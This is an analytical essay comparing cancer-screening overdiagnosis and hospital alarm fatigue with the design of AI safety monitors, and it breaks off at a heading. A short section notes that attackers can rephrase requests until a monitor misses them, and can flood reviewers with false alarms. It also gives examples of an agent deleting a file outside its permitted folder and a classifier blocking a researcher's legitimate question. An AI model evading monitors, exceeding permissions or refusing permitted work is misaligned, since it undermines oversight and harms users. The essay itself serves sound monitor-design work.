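Neuroblastoma is a cancer of immature nerve tissue that mostly affects young children. It seemed ideal for screening because the tumours release substances that show up in urine, and children diagnosed as babies do much better than older ones. *Neuroblastoma Screening at One Year of Age* (Schilling et al., 2002) compared about 1.5 million children screened in six German states with controls in the other states. Screening found 149 cases, but deaths were about the same in both groups, at 1.3 per 100,000 screened children and 1.2 per 100,000 controls. The rate of advanced disease didn't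 fall either.

Many neuroblastomas in infants shrink without treatment, and the test tended to find the less dangerous tumours. Of the 149 children whose tumours it found, 3 died, compared with 14 of the 55 who tested negative and later developed the disease. Schilling and colleagues estimated that about 7 in every 100,000 children had been overdiagnosed, which would be roughly 100 of the 149.

*Screening of Infants and Mortality Due to Neuroblastoma* (Woods et al., 2002) followed about 476,000 children in Quebec whose parents had been offered urine tests for the disease when the children were three weeks and six months old. Deaths from neuroblastoma were no lower than in Ontario, which did not screen. Japan, which had screened infants since the 1980s, stopped soon afterwards.

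### How researchers estimate overdiagnosis

Researchers can estimate overdiagnosis in a randomised trial by comparing the number of cancers diagnosed in the screened and control groups. If screening only brings diagnoses forward, the screened group will have more cancers at first, and the control group will catch up once screening stops. Any excess that remains is overdiagnosis.

The National Lung Screening Trial shows how much the waiting matters. It assigned 53,454 current and former heavy smokers in the United States to three yearly rounds of either low-dose CT scans or chest X-rays. After about six and a half years, the CT group had 1,060 lung cancers and the X-ray group had 941. Patz and colleagues (2014), in *Overdiagnosis in Low-Dose Computed Tomography Screening for Lung Cancer*, calculated from this excess that up to 18.5% of the cancers found by CT were overdiagnosed. By about 11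 years the totals were 1,701 and 1,681, and the same calculation gave about 3%. Most of what had looked like overdiagnosis was lead time. (X-rays may overdiagnose a few cancers as well, which would make 3% slightly too low.)

An estimate of overdiagnosis can also be too low if the control group starts screening when the trial ends, because screening then causes overdiagnosis in that group too. *The benefits and harms of breast cancer screening* (Independent UK Panel on Breast Cancer Screening, 2012) therefore relied on three trials that did not offer screening to the control group at the end. It estimated that overdiagnosed cancers made up about 11% of all breast cancers diagnosed from the start of screening to the end of a woman's life, and about 19% of those diagnosed while she was being invited to screening.

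Registry studies cover whole populations but have no control group, so researchers must estimate how many cancers there would have been without screening. The International Agency for Research on Cancer did this for thyroid cancer in 12 countries, in a report covered by ecancer. It compared the number of cases at each age with the pattern seen before ultrasound became common, and attributed about 90% of cases in South Korean women between 2003 and 2007 to overdiagnosis. If the true risk had risen for some other reason, such as obesity, the overdiagnosis estimate would include those extra cases too.

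Other researchers estimate overdiagnosis by modelling how tumours grow. Ryser and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis in a U.S. Breast Screening Cohort*, used records of 35,986 women and 82,677 mammograms to infer how long tumours stay detectable before they cause symptoms. For women screened every two years from 50 to 74, they estimated that 15.4% of the cancers found by screening were overdiagnosed, with a plausible range of 9.4% to 26.5%. Tumours that would never have progressed accounted for 6.1 percentage points. The other 9.3 points were growing tumours in women who would have died of something else before symptoms appeared. Because overdiagnosis depends on the patient as well as the tumour, it becomes more common with age even if the test doesn't change.

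### Lung, breast and prostate screening

In the lung trial, 24.2% of CT scans were positive, and 96.4% of the positives were false. The scans produced about 17,500 false alarms in a group of 26,722 people. But the CT group had 356 lung cancer deaths, compared with 443 in the X-ray group, a 20% lower death rate. The trial's report, *Reduced Lung-Cancer Mortality with Low-Dose Computed Tomographic Screening* (2011), is probably the best evidence in medicine that a test can be worth using even when nearly all its alarms are false.

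The trial produced about 200 false alarms for each death prevented. Most led only to more scans. Only 0.06% of them, or about ten in total, led to a major complication after an invasive procedure. Six people without lung cancer died within 60 days of an invasive procedure, though not necessarily because of it. So many false alarms were tolerable because doctors could check them cheaply and fairly safely.

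The UK panel estimated that inviting 10,000 women to breast screening for 20 years from the age of 50 would prevent 43 deaths from breast cancer and overdiagnose 129 women, or three for each death prevented. The panel warned that these numbers were uncertain, partly because the trials were decades old and treatment had improved since. In Sweden, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* that about 1.5% of women without breast cancer had a false positive. If the same rate applied to the women in the panel's estimate, seven rounds of screening would produce about 1,050 false alarms per 10,000 women, or about 25 for each death prevented. Many countries call back more women than Sweden, so their number would be higher.

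Prostate screening leads to more overdiagnosis. *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and Mansson, 2025) reported the final results of a trial of 162,236 men in eight countries. The trial offered slightly less than half of them repeated blood tests for prostate-specific antigen (PSA). After 23 years, deaths from prostate cancer were 13% lower in the screening group, or one death prevented for every 456 men invited.

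The paper also gives one death prevented for every 12 men diagnosed. These 12 must be the additional diagnoses that came with screening, because 14% of screened men were diagnosed, or about 64 of the 456, compared with 12% of men without screening, according to The ASCO Post's *Extended ERSPC Analysis Demonstrates Long-Term Mortality Benefit of PSA Screening for Prostate Cancer*. The same article reports that 28% of the screened men had at least one positive test, 89% of those who needed a biopsy agreed to one, and only 24% of biopsies found cancer. If each man who agreed had one biopsy, about 85 biopsies found no cancer for each death prevented.

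| Screening | Deaths prevented per 10,000 people offered it | False alarms per death prevented | Additional or overdiagnosed cancers per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung (CT, heavy smokers) | about 33 | about 200 | about 0.2 |
| Breast (UK panel's estimate) | 43 | about 25, at Sweden's rate | 3 |
| Prostate (PSA) | about 22 | about 85 biopsies | 12 |

The rows cover different lengths of time and different levels of risk, so small differences mean little. Lung screening has by far the most false alarms per death prevented but the fewest overdiagnosed patients. Ranking the three tests by false alarms alone would put it last, even though a man who has his prostate removed for a harmless tumour loses much more than one who needs a second scan.

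The results for prostate screening have improved with longer follow-up, because prostate cancer often takes decades to kill. After 16 years, Roobol and colleagues found that preventing one death took 628 invitations and 18 additional diagnoses. But in Tampere University's *Study confirms sustained reduction in prostate cancer mortality with PSA screening* (2025), the investigator Anssi Auvinen says the protection starts to fade once screening stops and is largely gone within nine years. Auvinen and the other researchers want future programmes to concentrate on high-risk men, and say MRI scans can reduce overdiagnosis.

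### What a false positive does to a person

A false positive can also discourage someone from returning for screening. *Association Between False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography in the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium Cohort* (2024) examined about 3.5 million mammograms from roughly a million American women. After a normal result, 76.9% returned for their next screening. The rate was 1.9 percentage points lower after a false positive that required only more imaging, 10.0 points lower if the woman had been advised to have a biopsy, and 15.9 points lower if she had been told to come back for another check in about six months.

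Women seem to tolerate a false alarm that is settled quickly. Months of uncertainty discouraged more of them than a biopsy did, perhaps because a biopsy gives a clear answer. The study was observational, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but it was large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

The effect on the whole programme is small. About 10% of the mammograms were false positives, so even if each had reduced the woman's likelihood of returning by the full 15.9 points, overall attendance would have fallen by only 1.6 points. The loss is more worrying than its size suggests because women who have had a false positive are somewhat more likely than others to develop breast cancer later.

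The distress from a false alarm can last for years after the all-clear. In *Long-Term Psychosocial Consequences of False-Positive Screening Mammography*, Brodersen and Siersma (2013) followed 454 Danish women with abnormal mammograms and compared them with women who had normal ones. Six months after the final diagnosis, women with false positives reported changes in inner calmness and outlook on life as large as those in women who had breast cancer. Three years after being declared free of cancer, they still reported more negative effects on all 12 of the study's measures than women with normal mammograms. The questionnaire answers don't show how many of the women were seriously unwell.

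### The NHS-Galleri trial

A blood test called Galleri checks for DNA fragments from many kinds of cancer at once. Its maker, GRAIL, funded a trial in England's National Health Service (NHS), in which 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 gave blood once a year for three years. The laboratory tested the samples from half the participants and stored the rest.

*Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reported a very low false positive rate, with a specificity of 99.55%. Of the 1,801 positive results, 937 were true and 864 were false. But the test missed 69% of the cancers that were found within a year of a blood sample. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?* mentions a firefighter, Anthony Arenz, whose Galleri result was negative but whose later MRI scan found an early kidney cancer.

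The share of positive results that were true fell from 58.0% in the first year to 50.4% in the second and 45.8% in the third. This was because the detection rate fell from 37.2% in the first round to about 27%, and the false positive rate rose a little in the third year. The first round had apparently already found many of the cancers that were easy to detect. The share of participants with a cancer barely changed, at 1.6% in the first round and 1.5% in the other two, even though the first round removes existing cancers.

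The trial failed in its main aim, which was to reduce the number of cancers found at stage III or IV, when the disease is advanced. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among the 12 cancer types chosen in advance, 706 people in the tested group and 688 in the control group had cancers at these stages. Stage IV cancers, which have spread to distant organs, were 14% less common in the tested group, but the confidence interval just reached no difference. Stage III cancers were more common, which could be good news if the test caught them before they reached stage IV.

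In the tested group, 3,637 people had a cancer diagnosis, compared with 3,400 in the control group. Sasieni and colleagues say they can't yet tell how many of the 237 extra diagnoses were overdiagnoses and how many were cancers found earlier. They lean towards early detection because, in case-control studies, patients with positive test results survived about as long as cancer patients in general, and overdiagnosed patients should survive longer. This evidence is indirect because those studies start with patients who already have a diagnosis.

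ecancer's *ASCO 2026* (2026), a conference report, says that screening found four times as many cancers in the Galleri group, 1,173 compared with 290. As a measure of benefit, this has the same weakness as a survival rate. The blood test found 937 cancers, but the tested group had only 237 more than the control group, so most of the 937 would probably have come to light during the trial anyway. A better sign is that diagnoses after an emergency fell from 286 to 225, since those patients tend to do worse.

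Experts disagree about what to do next. *Grail multicancer early detection test* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) quotes an editorial whose answer to whether the test is ready for the whole population is "an unambiguous 'no.'" A US advisory committee split over the test, and one member changed his vote twice. The NHS-Galleri researchers plan to repeat the analysis with another year of data, and results on deaths will take longer.

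The trial may have delayed diagnosis for people outside it. *Cancer Diagnostic Delay Rates Associated With a Population-Based Screening Trial* (2026) compared the eight English regions that hosted the trial with the other 13, using 1.9 million referrals for suspected head and neck, lung or upper digestive cancers. In the first six months, the share of patients who waited more than 28 days for an answer rose from 28.6% to 29.6% in the host regions and fell from 28.9% to 26.3% elsewhere. After adjustment, the gap was 3.4 percentage points. It grew to 4.8 points in the next six months, then faded.

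Positive tests can hardly explain all of that, as there were only 722 in the first year. Referrals in the host regions rose by about 24 per 100,000 people, which would be several thousand in total. Perhaps publicity about the trial sent more people to their doctors, or the regions differed in some way the study didn't capture. If the trial did cause the delays, it harmed patients who had never taken the test, and counting false positives would miss that harm.

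### AI-supported mammography

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a way to catch more cancers without more false alarms. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, according to Lund University, an AI system marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it.

Gommers and colleagues reported the final results for 105,934 women. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the gain came from a better detector and not just a lower threshold. AI also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

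The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, the ones that screening misses. These are diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due, or within two years of the last. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed only to show that AI was not much worse, and it did.

Overdiagnosis is harder to rule out. Together, the detection rates and interval cancers imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. So AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2. The remaining 1.2 would either have been found at a later screening or never have caused harm. Reassuringly, the detection rate improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and are often harmless. Later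 screening rounds should show whether the control group catches up.

### What carries over to AI monitors

A monitor can also correctly identify a rule breach that would have led to no harm, which is the counterpart of overdiagnosis. Suppose a coding agent has permission to change files in only one folder, and a monitor stops it from deleting a temporary file elsewhere that nobody needed. The agent broke the rule, so the block isn't a false alarm and a benchmark would count it as a success, even though the user lost some work and avoided no harm.

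A company therefore needs to know how much damage a monitor prevents. The number of real breaches it finds and the share of its alarms that are correct don't measure this, and Korean ultrasound screening would have scored well on both. The company could run an experiment for minor breaches, though nobody should run one on requests for help with a biological weapon. The monitor would record breaches without blocking them in a random sample of sessions, and the company would compare how often these sessions and the others end in lost data or a security problem. This comparison would allow for damage that would have been caught later anyway, when a test failed or a colleague read the code.

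In medicine too, false alarms are easier to tolerate when the response is mild. American radiologists could accept that 96% of positive results were false because a second scan was usually enough to identify the false ones, and Korean surgeons reduced the harm from thyroid screening by operating on a smaller share of patients. A monitor could likewise record a minor breach and let the agent continue.

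The biggest weakness of the analogy with cancer screening is that attackers, unlike tumours, adapt to avoid detection. A mammogram's detection rate will be much the same next year, but a monitor's rate from last year's tests may already be out of date, because an attacker can try different wordings until one gets through and then share it with others. An attacker can also set off false alarms on purpose to keep reviewers busy. The trials' lessons therefore apply better to accidental breaches by ordinary users and their agents than to deliberate attacks.

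Catching a harmless breach is also less clearly a waste of time than finding a harmless tumour. Removing one patient's harmless tumour does nothing for the next patient, but an agent that deletes the wrong temporary file may have a fault that would later make it delete a database, and its developers can fix that fault for everyone. A breach that looks harmless could also be an attacker's test run for a harmful one.

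A missed tumour can kill one person, but a harmful request that an AI monitor misses could in the worst case contribute to many deaths. A trial of 100,000 people can measure the average effect of cancer screening quite well, whereas a trial of 100,000 AI users would almost certainly contain no catastrophe, with or without the monitor. Screening and monitoring also differ in whom they protect. A woman who goes for a mammogram accepts the risk of a false alarm for the sake of her own health, but a vaccine researcher whose question a classifier blocks is hindered for the protection of other people.

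## Alarm fatigue in hospitals

A hospital's bedside monitors raise alarms all day and night, far more often than a screening test, which gives a patient one result every year or two. Doctors usually follow up a positive screening result, but nurses have to decide whether to go and look each time an alarm sounds. Hospitals therefore have some of the best evidence on how people respond when most alarms need no action.

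### How bedside monitors raise alarms

In an intensive care unit, sensors track a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. The monitor raises an alarm if a measurement stays outside its limits for a few seconds, if it detects an abnormal heart rhythm, or if a sensor comes loose.

According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, manufacturers deliberately choose default alarm limits with low specificity as a precaution. Staff can adjust the limits to suit a patient, but they often leave the defaults in place.

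*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat. The patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute, at or above the hospital's default upper limit of 130. Over six days, the monitor raised 15,433 alarms for the fast heart rate and 15,296 for the irregular rhythm. Alarms of all types averaged 211 an hour. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and switched the rhythm alarm to a silent message.

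### False alarms and alarms that need no action

Most of that patient's alarms were probably true, since the heart was beating fast and irregularly, but they didn't call for anything new. In a false alarm, by contrast, the monitor misreads the patient, as when someone brushing their teeth shakes the electrodes and the signal looks like a deadly heart rhythm.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, assessed whether alarms at a children's hospital were valid and whether they were actionable. A valid alarm correctly identified the patient's condition. An actionable alarm was a valid one that led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. In intensive care, 75.6% of alarms about a patient's condition were valid but only 12.9% were actionable. On a general ward, 38.9% were valid and 1.0%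 were actionable.

Even perfect sensors would leave many unnecessary alarms. If the hospital had removed every invalid alarm, about 17% of the remaining alarms in intensive care would have been actionable, and fewer than 3% on the ward. Better sensors reduce false alarms, but reducing valid alarms that need no action requires different alarm limits or a longer delay before the alarm sounds.

A valid alarm that needs no action resembles overdiagnosis, and acting on it can do harm. In the 1960s doctors thought that certain extra heartbeats led to cardiac arrest, so manufacturers built alarms for them and hospitals treated them with drugs. A trial published in 1989 found more deaths among patients who took the drugs than among those on placebo. Twenty-four years later, these heartbeats still set off more alarms than anything else in Drew and colleagues' hospital, 854,901 in a month, though the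 hospital had set those alarms to be silent.

### A month of alarms in five intensive care units

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from 461 patients in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013, a total of 2,558,760. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

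Four nurses with doctorates then checked 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms that the hospital considered important enough to sound aloud. They looked at seven electrical views of the heart, called leads, along with blood pressure and oxygen readings where available. For example, they counted an alarm for a stopped heart as false if blood pressure hadn't fallen or any lead still showed heartbeats. When pairs of nurses rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%. Overall, 88.8% of the alarms were false.

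One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in most leads, produced 45% of the alarms checked in the study. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms would still have been false. The false alarm rate also varied a lot by alarm type. About 32% of alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping, were false, compared with 95% for a slower rhythm that needs no treatment even when the alarm is true. The hospital later silenced the alarm for the slower rhythm and expected this to eliminate more than 4,000 audible alarms a month.

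Many of the false alarms came from a weak detector. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, at least one lead showed a heartbeat that the software had failed to use. Reading all the leads could therefore remove many false alarms without making the monitor less sensitive to real emergencies.

The length of an alarm delay matters even when the alarms are true. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, there were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Guidelines recommend treatment only if the rhythm lasts at least 30 seconds, which happened in 12 episodes. All 12 were life-threatening, so Drew and colleagues thought a 30-second delay would be too long. A 10-second delay would have removed 85% of these true alarms while still alerting staff to all 12 emergencies 20 seconds before the guideline's cutoff.

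Drew and colleagues showed how many alarms the staff were exposed to. They did not measure how the staff responded.

### How quickly nurses respond

For their 2015 study, Bonafide and colleagues put up to six cameras in each patient's room and filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. They timed how long the nurse took to enter the room or look in through a door or window after a potentially critical alarm. They included only alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. For each one, they counted the non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours. The table gives the response times from their statistical model, in minutes.

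| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 |

Response times tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward. In the ward's raw data, though, the median response was slightly faster after 80 or more alarms (8.3 minutes) than after fewer than 30 (9.8 minutes). The increase came from the slowest quarter of responses, which took more than 57.6 minutes after 80 or more alarms and more than 17.8 minutes after fewer than 30. Only 58 alarms on the ward were in the 80-or-more group.

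The study was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or how ill the patients were. Nurses may also have learned, correctly, that a particular patient's alarms rarely signaled a real problem. Laboratory experiments can separate these explanations better because researchers control how many warnings are false.

A larger study by the same group, covered in Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), did adjust for other factors. The researchers filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children, whose monitors raised 11,745 alarms. Only 50 were actionable, or about one in 235. The typical response took 10.4 minutes, and this time the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time.

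Other factors were linked to response time. Nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes. They took 5.5 minutes if the patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention, compared with 10.7 minutes otherwise. Nurses with one patient took 3.5 minutes, while those with more than two took 10.6 minutes. Nurses were also slower when family members were in the room, perhaps because they expected a parent to call for help. Bonafide and colleagues suggested that nurses were using rules of thumb to guess which alarms were life-threatening.

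The guesses seem to have been good. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, says nurses responded to actionable alarms in under a minute on average. So the typical response may have been slow only because nurses were correctly ignoring alarms that didn't matter.

The result isn't conclusive. If the second study defined actionable alarms as the first one did, that definition may account for part of the result, because a nurse who arrives within a minute is more likely to find a problem that still needs treatment. An average over 50 alarms can also hide a dangerously slow response. If nurses reached 49 of the children in 30 seconds and the other one in 15 minutes, the average would still be under a minute.

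Nurses with at least a year's experience took twice as long to respond to alarms as newer nurses, 8.8 minutes compared with 4.4. The slower responses could mean either that years of false alarms had worn them down or that they had become better at telling which alarms could wait.

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a busy hour has little effect on how quickly staff confirm alarms. The study covers 396,011 alarms over two months in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff typically confirmed the most serious alarms in 11 seconds and less serious ones in 132 seconds. An extra 100 alarms an hour was associated with an added delay of less than one second for the most serious alarms and about 21 seconds for the others. But pressing a button to confirm an alarm isn't the same as treating the patient, and the study could not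 distinguish true alarms from false ones.

### Deaths linked to alarms

In 2010 the press reported the death of a patient at a well-known American hospital. The patient's monitor had sounded several alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Drew and colleagues recount that federal investigators concluded alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

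A database kept by the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, contained 98 alarm-related events from January 2009 to June 2012, according to ECRI, a patient-safety organisation. Of these, 80 led to death, 13 to permanent loss of function and 5 to extra care or a longer stay. A separate database at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed 566 alarm-related deaths from January 2005 to June 2010, according to Becker's ASC's *Joint Commission issues alert on medical device alarm safety*.

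These counts prove that the problem can kill, but they don't measure how often it does. Hospitals report to the Joint Commission voluntarily, as *Joint Commission issues alert on alarm fatigue* notes, so an unknown share of deaths never reaches the database. The database also doesn't record how many patients were on monitors or how many alarms they set off, and a rate can't be calculated without one of those numbers. The two databases give very different totals, about 23 deaths a year in one and 103 in the other. An increase from one year to the next could just mean that publicity led more hospitals to report.

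"Alarm-related" is also broader than alarm fatigue. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert 50* lists failures to respond, devices that sound alike, and default settings that nobody changed. A patient could die because the limits were wrong and no alarm sounded. Neither database counts the patients whom an alarm saved, so a hospital can't determine from the deaths alone whether it should have fewer alarms.

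### Medication alerts

Hospital software also warns doctors about drug allergies, dangerous combinations and doses that look too high. These alerts resemble an AI agent's permission prompts because they interrupt someone who has already decided what to do, and one click usually dismisses them.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that two Saudi hospitals generated 4.4 million alerts for 5.1 million prescriptions, with more than three alerts for each drug ordered for an inpatient. Staff overrode 95% of the alerts.

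Many overrides are the right decision. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers read the medical records behind 382 alerts and judged 7.3% of the alerts clinically relevant. At that rate, a doctor could override about 93% of alerts without making a mistake. The share of relevant alerts across all drugs may well be higher, because the researchers picked 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode.

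Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, expert reviewers judged from 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate. For drug interactions in intensive care, reviewers approved none of the overrides in one study and 82% in another. The alerts, patients and reviewers' criteria all differed between studies, but a gap that wide suggests the criteria mattered a good deal. Only five of the 23 studies looked at harm from drugs, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more of it.

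Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts. Clinicians may have too much information to sort through, or may get used to an alert and stop noticing it. The researchers examined three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York, including 326,203 drug alerts and more than 1.2 million reminders about care such as vaccinations.

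Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each extra reminder per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year. The number of patients or visits made no difference. There was little sign that clinicians got used to new reminders. Of six introduced, only a flu-vaccine reminder had an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline, which was probably seasonal. Clinicians accepted less than 1% of drug alerts, so the rate had little room to fall further.

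The results suggest that removing repeats would help more than redesigning old alerts to look new. But ignoring reminders may cause some of the repeats. A doctor who ignores a vaccine reminder will probably see it again at the patient's next visit, while a doctor who gives the vaccine won't. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so people do seem to get used to some alerts.

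### Attempts to reduce alarms

Hospitals have repeatedly shown that they can reduce the number of alarms. Fewer studies have checked whether staff then respond faster, and very few have checked whether patients come to less harm. The review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) adds that researchers haven't agreed on a definition of alarm fatigue, which makes it hard to compare studies that report a reduction in it.

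Wider alarm limits can prevent most alarms. *The impact of wearable continuous vital sign monitoring on deterioration detection*, a systematic review, describes one project that reduced alarms from 11.41 to 2.01 per patient per day by repeatedly adjusting the limits. Another project reduced false alarms by 90%.

Delaying alarms also looks promising, because most are short. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026). Drew and colleagues cite an estimate that waiting 15 seconds instead of 5 could prevent 70% of alarms. But the estimate came from old recordings, so it doesn't measure how the extra ten seconds would affect patients.

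Fitting alarm limits to each patient has had mixed results. *Adaptive threshold-based alarm strategies for continuous vital signs monitoring* tested six new sets of rules on past data from ward patients. Used alone, each set improved overall performance only slightly or made it worse. Some combinations detected more complications with few extra alarms. This is encouraging, but the alarms were simulated, so the study did not test how nurses would respond to them.

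Nurses don't always notice much improvement. After one intensive care unit installed software for customising alarms, the share of nurses who said there were too many alarms fell from 68.2% to 54.5%, a difference that could be due to chance, according to *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*. In a pilot in another unit, new default limits and standard training were not enough to improve alarm fatigue, according to *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*.

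Some studies measured how staff responded to alarms. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, researchers gave intensive care nurses a guide to handling alarms. The share of alarms that nurses checked and dealt with properly rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. More than half still got a late or inadequate response, or none. Ancker and colleagues mention a hospital where the share of drug alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86% after irrelevant alerts were removed.

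There is less evidence on harm to patients. *Discrepancies between Promised and Actual AI Capabilities*, a review of ward monitoring, describes a study of 736 patients in which staff adjusted the alarm limits until there were 2.3 alarms per patient per day. Unplanned deaths and transfers to intensive care fell, but not by enough to rule out chance. The study also compared these results with the five months before the ward had the monitoring system, so even a clear fall in deaths would have shown that monitoring with few alarms was better than no monitoring, but not that it was better than monitoring with many alarms.

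A randomised trial in Melbourne directly tested the effect of using fewer alarms, though with a different device. In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) studied alarms that sound when a patient at risk of falling gets out of a bed or chair. They randomly assigned 18 wards to use fewer alarms or stop using them, and also randomised the month when each ward would change. A committee of hospital staff decided beforehand that the alarms would be worth their cost if they prevented at least 2 falls per 1,000 patient-days.

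With fewer alarms, the estimated fall rate was 0.22 per 1,000 patient-days higher than before. The upper confidence limit was just under 2, so the trial barely met its target. On wards told to stop using the alarms, the estimated rate was 0.90 higher, with an upper limit of 3.68, so the alarms could still have a worthwhile benefit. Patients on those wards reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less.

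The committee's margin of 2 extra falls per 1,000 patient-days was generous. Over the trial's 157,037 patient-days, it would mean about 314 more falls. Many wards also failed to follow the plan. Those told to stop using alarms did so in only 29 of the 45 months under that rule, and staff could still use an alarm if they thought a patient needed one. When the groups are more alike than planned, it is easier to conclude that reducing alarms does no harm.

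Keeping too many alarms is risky, as is removing them entirely. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, and 30 of them found mainly negative effects, such as interruptions and extra work. In some cases staff deliberately turned the alarms off, so patients also lost the protection of true alarms.

A German hospital did the opposite and made its low blood pressure alarm more cautious, raising the limit from 60 mmHg to 65 or 70, depending on how staff measured the pressure. *Do higher alarm thresholds for arterial blood pressure lead to less perioperative hypotension?* (Meidert, Hornung and colleagues, 2022) compared 4,222 operations from before and after the change. Even short periods of low pressure during surgery are linked to kidney and heart damage, so an earlier warning should have helped.

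The share of readings below 65 barely changed, from 6.05% to 5.99%. The share of patients with at least one low reading fell from 80.3% to 74.5%, and a smaller difference remained after adjustment for age, health and length of surgery. But the improvement was limited to patients who had very few low readings. Operations with many low readings became slightly more common, so the patients in most danger did not benefit. Meidert and colleagues had no control group, and the hospital hadn't told its anaesthetists about the new limits. An anaesthetist is usually already watching the patient, so an earlier alarm may add less in an operating theatre than on a ward where the nurse is down the corridor.

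## Do false alarms make people ignore true ones?

The two filmed studies of nurses had conflicting results on whether a run of useless alarms slows the response to the next one. Psychologists have run laboratory experiments to test for the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have had many false alarms respond to true ones more slowly or not at all. Other researchers have looked for it in air traffic control, tornado warnings and computer security.

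### Matching responses to the odds

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a task that demanded concentration and coordination. Alarms interrupted them, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to all the alarms or to none.

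Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of alarms are true and a person responds to a random quarter of them, they miss three-quarters of the real emergencies. By the threshold rule, that person should respond to every alarm if a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm, and to none if it is less than three times as bad.

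In the worked example, 80 of 1,080 alarms are true, so reviewers who matched their response rate to the share of true alarms would investigate about 7% of them. If they chose those alarms at random, they would catch about 6 of the 80 harmful sessions. With the lower threshold, about 0.5% of alarms are true, and they would probably catch none. But Bliss and colleagues didn't test alarms that were true less than 25% of the time, so these numbers are not predictions.

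In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) tested a wider range, from 10% to 90% true alarms, in four experiments with 256 people. Participants used an alarm to help with a quality-control task while doing other work. The researchers varied the share of true alarms by changing how often faults occurred, so the experiments show how people react to a low base rate.

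In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, most people left a significant number unanswered. This cry-wolf effect was much smaller in the second experiment, where participants could check each alarm against the underlying data by taking time away from another task. It stayed small in the third, where checking took more effort, but in the fourth, the benefit of checking also depended on how much other work people had.

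Manzey and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but much more slowly when only 25% were. So people may slow down suddenly once the share of true alarms falls below some point, instead of slowing steadily as it falls. For most AI monitors that look for rare harms, that share would be well below 25%.

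### Compliance and reliance

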